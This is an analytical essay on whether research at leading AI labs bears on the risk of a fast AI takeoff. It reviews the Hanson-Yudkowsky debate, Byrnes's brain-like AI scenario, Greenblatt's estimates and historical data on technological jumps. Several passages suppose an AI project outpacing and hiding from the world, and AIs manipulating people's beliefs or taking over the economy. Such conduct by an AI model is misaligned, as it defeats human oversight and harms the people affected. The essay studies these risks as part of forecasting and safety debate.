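# Does research at leading AI labs matter to the risk of a fast takeoff?

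## The argument and the terms it depends on

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff is one that lasts days to months, which would leave governments, companies and the public almost no time to notice and correct a mistake. Researchers disagree about whether a fast takeoff is likely.

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, among them Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. These leading labs look like the obvious place to watch for the start of a takeoff, but there is an argument that they are the wrong place. It appears to have no standard text. The version below is a reconstruction from several authors, each of whom supplies a part:

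1. A fast takeoff needs a jump: one advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate.
2. Incremental research, which improves an existing method by many small steps, rarely produces jumps.
3. The leading labs do incremental research.
4. So the labs' research has little bearing on a fast takeoff, and people who worry about one should turn their attention elsewhere.

Step 1 comes from an older picture of how a takeoff would begin. The economist Robin Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, described the prototype, though he doubts it will happen. A small team finds a big innovation in the basic design of its AI system, and the improved system helps the team find several more. Within hours to months, the team and its AI outdo the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as innovation or theft. Nearly everything in that story depends on the first big innovation.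 Hanson also allowed for a variant without it, in which a system grows past some natural threshold and its abilities rise out of proportion to its size. This variant poses a difficulty for step 2, since ordinary incremental growth could carry a system across a threshold.

The usual support for step 2 is the history of technology. The research group AI Impacts measures the size of a jump, which it calls a discontinuity, by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), the group called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low" for all technologies. It knew of no compelling argument that a large jump was more likely in AI, though it called the question open.

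Step 3 describes what the labs mostly do. Their work centres on large language models (LLMs), which learn first by predicting text, and which the labs improve with more computing power, more data and many technical refinements. The essayist Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists six landmark discoveries that led to today's models, beginning with the neural networks of the 1950s. Six in about seventy years suggests that steady refinement is the norm, but three of the six date from 2017 or later, which makes the step less secure.

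Even if all three premises hold, step 4 does not quite follow. Jumps might be rare in the labs and rarer still outside them, in which case the labs would remain the best place to look. To justify looking elsewhere, the argument needs the further premise that a jump is more likely to come from outside the leading labs than from inside them.

### Speed, jumps and locality

Much of the disagreement over step 1 comes from treating three properties of a takeoff as one. Speed is how long the takeoff lasts in calendar time. Discontinuity is whether it contains a jump. Locality is whether one project pulls far ahead of everyone else. A takeoff can be fast, discontinuous or local without being either of the other two. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA likewise lists speed, continuity and the concentration of power among AI systems as separate factors.

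In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson imagined a large community of AI developers who share standards and components. The whole sector might grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead of the others.

Early aviation began with a jump in capability, but rapid progress did not follow. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, when nobody else could do anything comparable. But as the author J. Storrs Hall pointed out in a comment on Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, scientists ignored the flight for years, and almost no money went into aviation before 1910. The Wrights also did not come to dominate the industry.

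Northern Europe in the Industrial Revolution is an example of locality. Hanson remarked in 2011 that the region came closer to taking over the world than Edinburgh did, though Edinburgh started earlier. The region's rise took generations, and British output over the period follows a fairly smooth curve.

Whether a takeoff contains a jump also depends on what one measures, so two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about it. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The proportional gain in IQ is the same in both years, but the later year changes society more than all the years before it.

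The term "slow takeoff" is also confusing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Alexander notes that output now takes about 25 years to double, which is growth of a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year means 100 per cent. Christiano's scenario is called a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with one in which no four-year doubling comes first. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Definitions based on duration also conflict. CeSIA's textbook describes a slow takeoff as gradual improvement over "months or years", so a smooth takeoff of six months would be slow by the textbook's definition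 and fast by the one at the start of this section.

Once the three properties are separated, step 1 is much more plausible as a claim about local takeoffs than about fast ones. A tiny team that overtakes the whole world in a few weeks must have found something extraordinary, but an industry that is already large could in principle speed up without any single extraordinary discovery.

### Three ways for lab research to matter

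"Relevant" is ambiguous too. Lab research might be relevant as a source, if the takeoff will start in a leading lab, or as evidence, if progress in the labs indicates how near a takeoff is, wherever it starts. The labs might also be relevant as the right target for oversight and safety work.

One commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay about AI developed outside the LLM tradition, objected that the success of LLMs is the only reason people expect drastic change soon, partly because LLMs might help to invent whatever replaces them. If the commenter is right, lab progress is good evidence about when a takeoff will happen, even if the takeoff uses a different method and happens somewhere else.

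Hanson's 2017 essay gives an example of a source that is not a target. He argued that firms that build powerful AI have their own reasons to keep control of it, and that law, competition and social norms deal with organisations that go wrong. On this view, outsiders have little reason to worry now about how a lab controls its systems, however capable those systems may become, unless a local takeoff is likely.

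The choice of target depends on how sudden the takeoff is as well as where it happens. Alexander writes that if the change is gradual, people will see it coming, and the useful work is building the capacity to steer governments and companies. If it is sudden, the technical methods for making an AI safe have to be ready beforehand, and the outcome depends heavily on whoever builds the first system.

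Step 4 shifts between these senses. The claim that lab research has little bearing on a fast takeoff is about the source, but the claim that attention should move is about the target, and it also depends on the assumption that the labs have little to offer as evidence.

### From a small team to a few rich companies

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in 2008, they had a small project in mind. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves its own tools in private, uses the better tools to improve them again, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose group first showed the public the computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood what computers could do long before most people, and he had a skilled team working on tools for making better tools.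 But in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite itself would differ from evolution and human science because it could redesign the very thing doing the improving. Evolution improved animals over an immense period while the process itself hardly changed, and people have improved science and technology for centuries using the same brains. With a self-rewriting AI, each gain would help produce the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected this process to achieve little below some threshold but to make the AI's abilities shoot up above it, an event the debaters called "foom".

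By December 2008 Hanson had concluded that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". He had earlier listed conditions that put one competitor far ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy" design, where quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. Information leaks reduce the lead, because rivals can copy the leader. So the dispute came down to how much of an AI's ability lies in its architecture, which one team might discover, and how much in its content, the mass of particular knowledge and skill that takes a whole industry to build up. Hanson imagined twenty deep insights about architecture, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by about a million (2 to the power of 20), which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world.

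Hanson thought Yudkowsky was predicting growth of over twenty orders of magnitude in roughly a week, or a doubling about every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky did not accept the figure. He expected it to take some number of years to bring an AI to the critical point, after which an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude would be enough for it to develop nanotechnology, and growth would then continue. He added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Hanson objected that the world might spot such an AI after one year and use the second to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for two years before. Two years is much longer than the days or months of a fast takeoff, so Yudkowsky's case depended more on one project getting far ahead of all the others than on how quickly it did so.

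When the two met again in person in 2011, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe the kind of project he had in mind. It would be a programming team, much like the hopeful AI projects of the time, that added some deep insights of its own to the published research. He guessed that about ten major insights into intelligence were still missing.

Training a leading AI model now takes data centres and budgets that only a few rich companies can supply. Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* still argue over how to judge Yudkowsky's old expectation that real AI would probably come from "a small group rather than a large industry". Christiano has drawn attention to that expectation, though one commenter points out that he did not list it as a failed prediction.

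The concentration of AI in a few companies matters to the argument. Step 4 would have made little sense in 2008, when there were no giant labs to turn attention away from. The concentration also somewhat weakens the objection to a local takeoff. Hanson's test was whether a team that starts out small on a global scale could overtake the rest of the world, and a company with billions to spend on computing starts much closer to doing that than a team in a basement.

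### Which steps the four positions accept

Byrnes expects the danger to come from a new kind of AI that a small group will develop outside the main line of lab research. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in highly profitable technologies, and his position is compatible with all four steps of the argument. It also supplies the argument's missing premise that the jump is more likely to come from outside.

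Hanson agrees with steps 2 and 3 and extends step 2 to everyone, since he thinks a jump is no more likely to come from a basement than from a big company. He mostly accepts step 1 for local takeoffs. He accepts the first half of step 4 but rejects the second, because he thinks there is no better place to direct the attention.

People who think a leading lab could make the decisive breakthrough accept step 1 and can accept that jumps are rare. Some deny step 2 because enough small improvements might push a system past a threshold. Others deny step 3 because the labs also look for new methods. Both groups reject step 4, since an event that is rare in the labs may be even rarer everywhere else.

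Christiano rejects step 1. If gradual research can speed itself up, a takeoff could become very fast without any jump. The conclusion might then be false even if steps 2 and 3 are true, because the labs' incremental work would be driving the takeoff.

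## The view that the danger is a new kind of AI from outside the main line of lab research

Anyone who argues for looking away from the leading labs needs a reason to expect the jump to come from somewhere else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera who trained as a physicist and studies brain algorithms, gives a detailed one in *Foom & Doom 1* (published in June 2025 and annotated in July 2026). He predicts that a small group will discover a learning method far more powerful than the LLM, and he expects that method to go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most.

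Byrnes thinks LLMs will never become fully general AI, whatever developers add to them. His test for such an AI is whether it could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, all without human help. He does not argue for his pessimism about LLMs in the essay and says only that the world will find out "quite soon". He tentatively guesses that superintelligence will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

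### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units. He takes it to be more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and learns nearly everything it knows. The design must be fairly compact, because it has to fit into the human genome and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors on the savannah needed. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack, and that the labs compensate with huge amounts of computing power and engineering.

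This leads Byrnes to a more radical picture of AI than most people at the labs have. Economists tend to assume that people will have to adapt AI to each new kind of work, and many AI researchers expect AI to do this adapting. Byrnes thinks neither will be necessary. People can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, and he expects the same of a brain-like AI.

The cortex shows that a better learning method is physically possible, but a small group may still be unable to find it. Byrnes himself notes that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced a working theory.

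Some readers also doubt that the cortex differs so much from current AI. One commenter pointed out that several rival designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most LLMs, and took this as a sign that scale matters more than the algorithm. Another answered that all these designs might share a limitation. A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain, thought LLMs lack a counterpart to those deeper regions rather than to the cortex. In that case, the labs could add the missing parts to an LLM, and the next kind of AI would grow out of their existing work.

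### One graphics card, thirty person-years, two years

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train an AI of human ability from scratch and run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². In practice, he expects researchers to train on something like ten Nvidia H100 data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. These figures roughly agree, since ten H100s at full speed perform about 10²² operations in two weeks. A commenter's estimate for all the computation in a human lifetime is about fifteen times higher, at 3 × 10²³, but even that much computation cost only around $200,000 in 2025.

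Byrnes thinks that at such prices, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence once the method was known. This is one reason he doubts that regulating large data centres would help much.

Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of work in two years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI increasingly automates its own development, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes estimates that 0 to 2 years would pass between the time when the new method seems irrelevant and the arrival of superintelligence. At the low end, the method would go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in a single training run, perhaps within a week.

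Even Byrnes's slowest case, which lasts two years, could include a fast takeoff. Two years is too long for a fast takeoff, but he counts from when the AI is still far below human ability, and going from human level to superintelligence takes up only part of that time.

He expects hardly anyone to use the new AI before it becomes superintelligent. Research this cheap would not depend on early revenue, and engineers would gain more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. He compares its likely reputation shortly before the takeoff to that of probabilistic programming today, a small field with some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. If he is right, people could not foresee the takeoff from progress at the leading labs or from economic statistics.

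### Why the AI would not stall at human level

LLMs get most of their ability by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks imitation produces useful skills quickly but cannot take an LLM much beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would learn from people only as people learn from one another. Someone who hears a remark they do not understand asks what it means instead of just repeating it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas an LLM trained on no grammatical text would not.

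An AI that cannot copy human knowledge has to work everything out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time, especially next to LLMs. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He says it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to take it far beyond. He thinks any obstacle that could keep a brain-like AI from superintelligence would already have kept it from doing useful intellectual work. Once developers had the brain's algorithm, they could also improve on the brain in obvious ways, such as adding neurons, raising the speed, strengthening the AI's curiosity or merging what several copies had learned.

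None of this requires recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a rough formula in 2014:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

People who expect LLMs to lead to a sudden takeoff usually think that recalcitrance (how hard the AI is to improve) will rise steadily, but that optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving it) will rise even faster because AI systems will be doing AI research. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low once somebody has the right method, so ordinary human effort will be enough for a sudden takeoff.

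He accepts that the AI might start improving itself towards the end, which would make a short period even shorter. But he thinks Yudkowsky gives self-improvement too much weight, because an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be excellent at most other things, and the critical part would be over. His scenario therefore depends almost entirely on the initial jump, as step 1 of the argument requires.

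### "Someone would have already found it"

One objection is that companies have spent enormous sums on better AI, so they should have found a much better method if it existed. Byrnes grants that such breakthroughs are rare but lists a few: Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

Most of these are weak precedents. Nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on luggage or the shape of baseball bats, and gaps in nuclear physics delayed the chain reaction. But Byrnes argues that a gap in the theory of learning could likewise be delaying the next kind of AI. He also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework.

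Byrnes also gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He doubted that billions of dollars would necessarily have produced a proof. He added that a proof might be hard to find even if it was simple, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

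The proof is extremely complicated. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, an early look suggests that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast set of ideas linking number theory to other parts of mathematics. Somebody may yet find a shorter proof, and one theorem is little evidence about brains. But the example no longer helps Byrnes much, because the proof is so complicated and came from a company that had invested heavily in LLMs.

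### Are LLMs just another research tool?

The proof matters more for Byrnes's claim about the role of LLMs in research. Some of his critics expect LLMs to discover the next kind of AI themselves, which would make the discovery a product of the labs' existing work. Byrnes replied that LLMs would help researchers only in the way Google and programming software do. He did not think LLMs would become good enough to do research autonomously.

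The comparison to a search engine is now hard to defend, because search engines do not contribute ideas of the kind Claude is reported to have contributed. Alpöge directed the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to a setting that offered a chance to combine two ideas. But he says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

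Still, the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, according to an account in *Quanta Magazine* that Torres cites, so it is not a case of autonomous research. Other results involved less guidance. The same account mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. In August Anthropic described a new result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the hypothesis. Claude had been asked to attack the hypothesis itself and produced this result as an unplanned by-product.

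Byrnes could answer that discovering a new learning method takes a different kind of thinking from proving theorems. Thane Ruthenis, apparently writing before the Riemann proof, called all mathematical results by AI up to then "conceptually stale". On this view, even the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was laboriously built from known parts. Mathematicians will need time to establish how many new ideas the Riemann proof contains. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof with near certainty.

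But Byrnes's own estimates weaken this defence. If training a brain-like AI takes ten chips and two weeks, a lab with 100,000 chips could have its models test 10,000 candidate designs at once. A method that takes less compute to train is easier to find by automated search, and the leading labs have the strongest models and the most chips.

Byrnes also said that if LLMs did find the new method, he was "not sure I even care", because the danger he wants people to prepare for comes after the discovery. That is a reasonable way to choose a topic for safety research, but it is not a reason to ignore the labs, since the discovery would then probably happen inside one.

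### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in the comments on Byrnes's essay. He gave a chance of about 3 per cent that a small team, with less computing power than 32 H100s, takes an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in less than two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other developers are not deliberately holding back. Greenblatt did not consider the figure very stable and said he would go slightly higher out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

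He estimated about a 10 per cent chance of a jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20 per cent chance of one before extremely powerful superintelligence. He equated two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

The 3 per cent covers only a small part of what Byrnes has in mind. If a small team took eighteen months to reach superintelligence, Byrnes would be right, but Greenblatt's two-week event would not have happened. The 10 per cent is more useful for judging how likely a jump is. Greenblatt thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate the possibility of a jump. But the 10 per cent includes jumps made inside the leading labs, so it is not a reason to look outside them.

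Greenblatt expects a slower takeoff mainly because people usually build a bad version of a technology before a good one. An early, inefficient version of the new method would need far more computing power than the final one, and developers could combine it with LLMs. So he expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much larger cluster of chips will train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

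The gradual view predicted massive investment beforehand, unlike the view that AI will arrive suddenly from a small team. Greenblatt also treats this as evidence of about two to one for the gradual view. Somebody who was 90 per cent sure of the sudden view would drop to about 82 per cent, so the evidence should not settle the matter for people with strong opinions.

The two also interpret the history of Go differently. Greenblatt pointed out that programs took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go, and that imitating human players helped some of them improve. He estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled level, two standard deviations above the median, to 7.5 standard deviations above it, far better than the best human. For AI in general, he expects each tenfold increase in effective compute to add only about 1.2 standard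 deviations around the level of the top humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more effective compute.

Byrnes replied that LLMs are like the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and that the new method he describes is like AlphaGo and its successors. AlphaGo was the DeepMind system that beat the world's best players. Greenblatt answered that the analogy implies a different course of events from the essay's. By that analogy, he said, LLMs would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the new method would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing power.

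### What would slow it down?

Byrnes asks people who expect a gradual takeoff what would keep the new AI, once it can do impressive work, below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further experiments. He cannot think of anything. If researchers got stuck, they could turn to about 100,000 neuroscience papers. The details in those papers would be much easier to use once somebody understood the brain's algorithm in outline.

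Greenblatt suggests that inefficiency could slow the takeoff. The first version of the new kind of AI might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain does over a lifetime, and closing that gap would take time. Until then, progress would also depend on how fast developers could obtain more chips. Byrnes later argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the history of LLMs contains fewer such efficiency gains than people think.

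Another commenter argued that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many separate improvements, perhaps twenty. Researchers who had found a few of them might still need years to find the rest. Byrnes answered that an AI with only some of the parts would do nothing that LLMs cannot already do, so nobody would notice it until the work was almost finished. A third reader's comparison supports Byrnes. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

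After this exchange, Byrnes's scenario is still coherent, but he has little positive evidence for its speed. He cannot think of a rate-limiter, but that is a weak reason to believe there is none, particularly for a method nobody has discovered yet. Efficiency is a plausible rate-limiter.

### Others who expect a successor to LLMs

Several of the best-known researchers in AI share Byrnes's doubts about LLMs. Few of them share his fears.

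Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta around the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about a billion dollars in March 2026. The company develops "world models", systems that learn largely from video and other sensor data to predict how the physical world behaves. LeCun has long argued that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence. But he expects progress towards it to be gradual, without one decisive discovery, and he dismisses the idea that AI threatens human survival.

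Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that LLMs imitate people and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. He also thought that anyone who understood a squirrel's mind would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, which is close to Byrnes's view that the hard part comes early. However, Sutton expects AI to succeed humanity and thinks people could take pride in that.

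Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, holds the view closest to Byrnes's. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years of progress through scale were giving way to a new age of research, and that current models generalise far worse than people do. He guessed that an AI able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. Sutskever takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, but he said he had come to attach more importance to releasing AI gradually so that the public could see what it can do, which Byrnes's scenario would leave no time for.

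The work of LeCun and Sutskever supports the idea that the next kind of AI could come from outside the leading labs, but neither of them works in a small, obscure group. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Companies of that size are easy to find and watch, whereas Byrnes worries most about researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results for anyone to use.

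## The view that no one will produce a sudden jump, and the historical record behind it

Robin Hanson does not expect a sudden jump from anyone, whether a leading lab or a small group with a new theory of the brain. His reasons come from the economics of innovation and hardly depend on how AI works. He argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that the occasional big one adds only a modest share.

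### Why big innovations should average out

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when much of it comes from a few big innovations. In *How Different AGI Software*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that lumpiness depends on how broad a field is. A small team inside a firm can work in secret and find something that makes the firm's product much better, so a firm's fortunes can change suddenly. A nation contains so many such teams that even a brilliant new washing machine barely affects its total output, so nations grow much more steadily than firms.

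Hanson thinks human-level AI would be more like a nation than a product, because it would have to cover nearly every mental task that matters to an economy. A program that plays Go is more like a single product, so DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did little to change his mind. In another Overcoming Bias essay, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he adds that "mental tasks" is an even broader category than energy or transport, and that no single insight has ever transformed either of those overnight.

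Suppose an economy has a hundred equally important mental tasks. A discovery that triples output on one of them raises the total by 2 per cent. To triple the total, the discovery would have to triple output on all hundred.

This reasoning assumes that the tasks improve separately. If they all rely mainly on one learning method, a better method could improve them all at once. Hanson discussed a version of this problem in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), also on Overcoming Bias. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI would consist of many specialised services. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that in deep learning, a system that learns a whole task usually beats one that people assemble from parts. Hanson replied that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that broader systems would need more.

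The objection looks stronger now than it did in 2019, since the same LLM can translate, write software and prove theorems. Progress on these tasks is no longer separate, so Hanson cannot rely on their variety alone to make overall progress gradual. But the shared method might still improve in small steps. Hanson thinks it will, because he sees intelligence as a large collection of tools, none of them fully general, while Byrnes thinks a simple core accounts for most of it.

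In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson also mentions the records for the best locomotive since about 1800. The biggest jumps in those records make up a small part of the total improvement.

Hanson proposed a more direct test in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a 2018 Overcoming Bias essay. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution looks almost the same in most fields. Hanson reasoned that if machine learning advanced in unusually big steps, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. He expected not to find this. But he noticed that the test would fail if researchers cite a paper according to its rank within its field, because the distribution would then look the same however big the field's steps were. He considered this unlikely, but the test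 would be more convincing if this distribution were known to differ between fields that advance in big steps and fields that do not.

One reader replied with the example of the first atomic bomb. Many small improvements went into it, and none of them alone raised the explosive yield above zero, but together they raised it to 22 kilotons.

### Why Hanson would rather wait

Hanson thinks AI could transform the economy quickly, but he does not expect the change to be local. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary in which he expects a transition lasting about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, after which the world economy may double every few months.

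Hanson thinks most worried people have started too early. He does not suggest that they turn from the leading labs to another group of AI developers.

In the 2019 interview, Hanson said that the case for an early start is stronger if progress is lumpy. Suppose AI of human ability is two centuries away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year. Hanson agreed that half a per cent is high enough to justify doing something now. If AI depends on many small steps, the delays and lucky breaks largely cancel out. With a hundred independent steps, each as unpredictable as the single discovery but taking only two years on average, the total would be 200 years, give or take about 20, and the chance of AI arriving next year would be practically zero.

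Hanson therefore recommends investing money now to pay for more research later, when people can see what the dangerous systems look like. He compares early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or addiction to social media. He would keep a few people watching for signs of trouble and doesn't object to small groups studying unlikely scenarios on small budgets. But he would like more of the people who study the future to work on subjects other than AI.

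### Wei Dai's other reasons for urgency

In his 2017 essay on Overcoming Bias, Hanson claimed that a local takeoff was the main reason for society at large to worry about AI now. The only other reason he recognised was a wish to keep all future generations under the tight control of the present one, which he thought would be very hard and not obviously worthwhile.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, replied in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which he drafted in 2017 and published after Hanson returned to the subject in 2019. Dai gave four reasons that do not require one project to get far ahead:

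- People's property rights may not survive once AIs are far more capable than people, even if many AIs are equally capable.
- An AI that reliably keeps to human values may cost much more to design and run. If the first AIs of human ability lack such values, safer ones may never catch up.
- AIs may take over the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by ours.
- Superintelligent AIs could manipulate people's beliefs and values, so secure property would not be enough to protect anyone.

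Hanson answered that what matters is how much warning people get, and whether they can then devote a lot of resources to the problem. One reader thought developers would work on control anyway, because an uncontrollable AI is useless. Several others doubted that a late rush of money would work. One pointed out that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. Dai added that AI safety was not mainly short of money, and that putting off research does not produce more researchers later.

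Hanson also replied that human-level AI was not "remotely close", and in the 2019 interview he put it at least a century away. Dai had quoted Christiano's estimates of a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35 per cent chance within twenty, and Hanson was happy to bet against them. Dai admitted that he knew of no really good argument that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades.

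Hanson's advice to wait depends on his estimate that AI is a century or more away, which now looks much too long. Progress in small steps makes an early surprise unlikely only if many steps remain, since AI can arrive soon without any jump if few are left. Dai's reasons would then be urgent even if Hanson is right that progress is not lumpy.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts spent several years checking how often technologies really do jump. For each technology, the researchers chose a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and collected the historical records. They then compared each new record with the earlier trend. For a trend that rises by a steady amount each year, the calculation in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* comes to this:

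size of jump = (new record − old record) ÷ previous gain per year − years between the records

Superconductors are a good example. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, and physicists want that temperature to be as high as possible. In 1911 physicists discovered the first superconductor, mercury, which has to be colder than 4.2 kelvin (4.2 degrees above absolute zero). The record then rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1986 it stood at around 30 kelvin, and in 1987 a compound called YBCO raised it to over 90.

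A rise of 60 kelvin at 0.41 kelvin a year would have taken about 146 years. It took only one year, so the jump equalled about 145 extra years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts uses less rounded figures and gets 140 years.

The biggest scientific surprise came a year before the biggest jump. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, and they did not expect to find it in a ceramic. The discovery of the first ceramic superconductor in 1986 won a Nobel Prize, but it raised the record temperature by only as much as 26 years of progress at the earlier rate. A related material made the 140-year jump in 1987. After that the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times as fast as before.

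AI Impacts counts jumps equal to at least ten years of progress and calls those of at least a hundred years large. It calls a jump robust if the new record clearly broke an established trend. Many apparent jumps fail this test because the older data are so sparse or noisy that nobody could have predicted the next record with any confidence.

### What the two surveys found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years' worth of progress, and fifteen had at least one equal to a hundred or more. Of the 63 events that produced jumps, only ten produced one that was both large and robust.

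Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had a large and robust jump. Such jumps were rare, averaging about one per trend every thousand years, but they accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend.

In 2018, AI Impacts called the base rate of jumps "extremely low", when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), the full study, concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. It still supports the claim that incremental research rarely produces jumps, but less strongly than the 2018 statement did.

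An invention's fame turned out to be a poor guide to whether it caused a sudden jump in progress. Penicillin did not produce a jump in the trend in American syphilis deaths, partly because treatment was already improving quickly. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 increased the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day by perhaps 10 to 25 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, though the data are doubtful.

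The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had probably not been thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each one, he judged that 19 had seen a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24 per cent of the sample.

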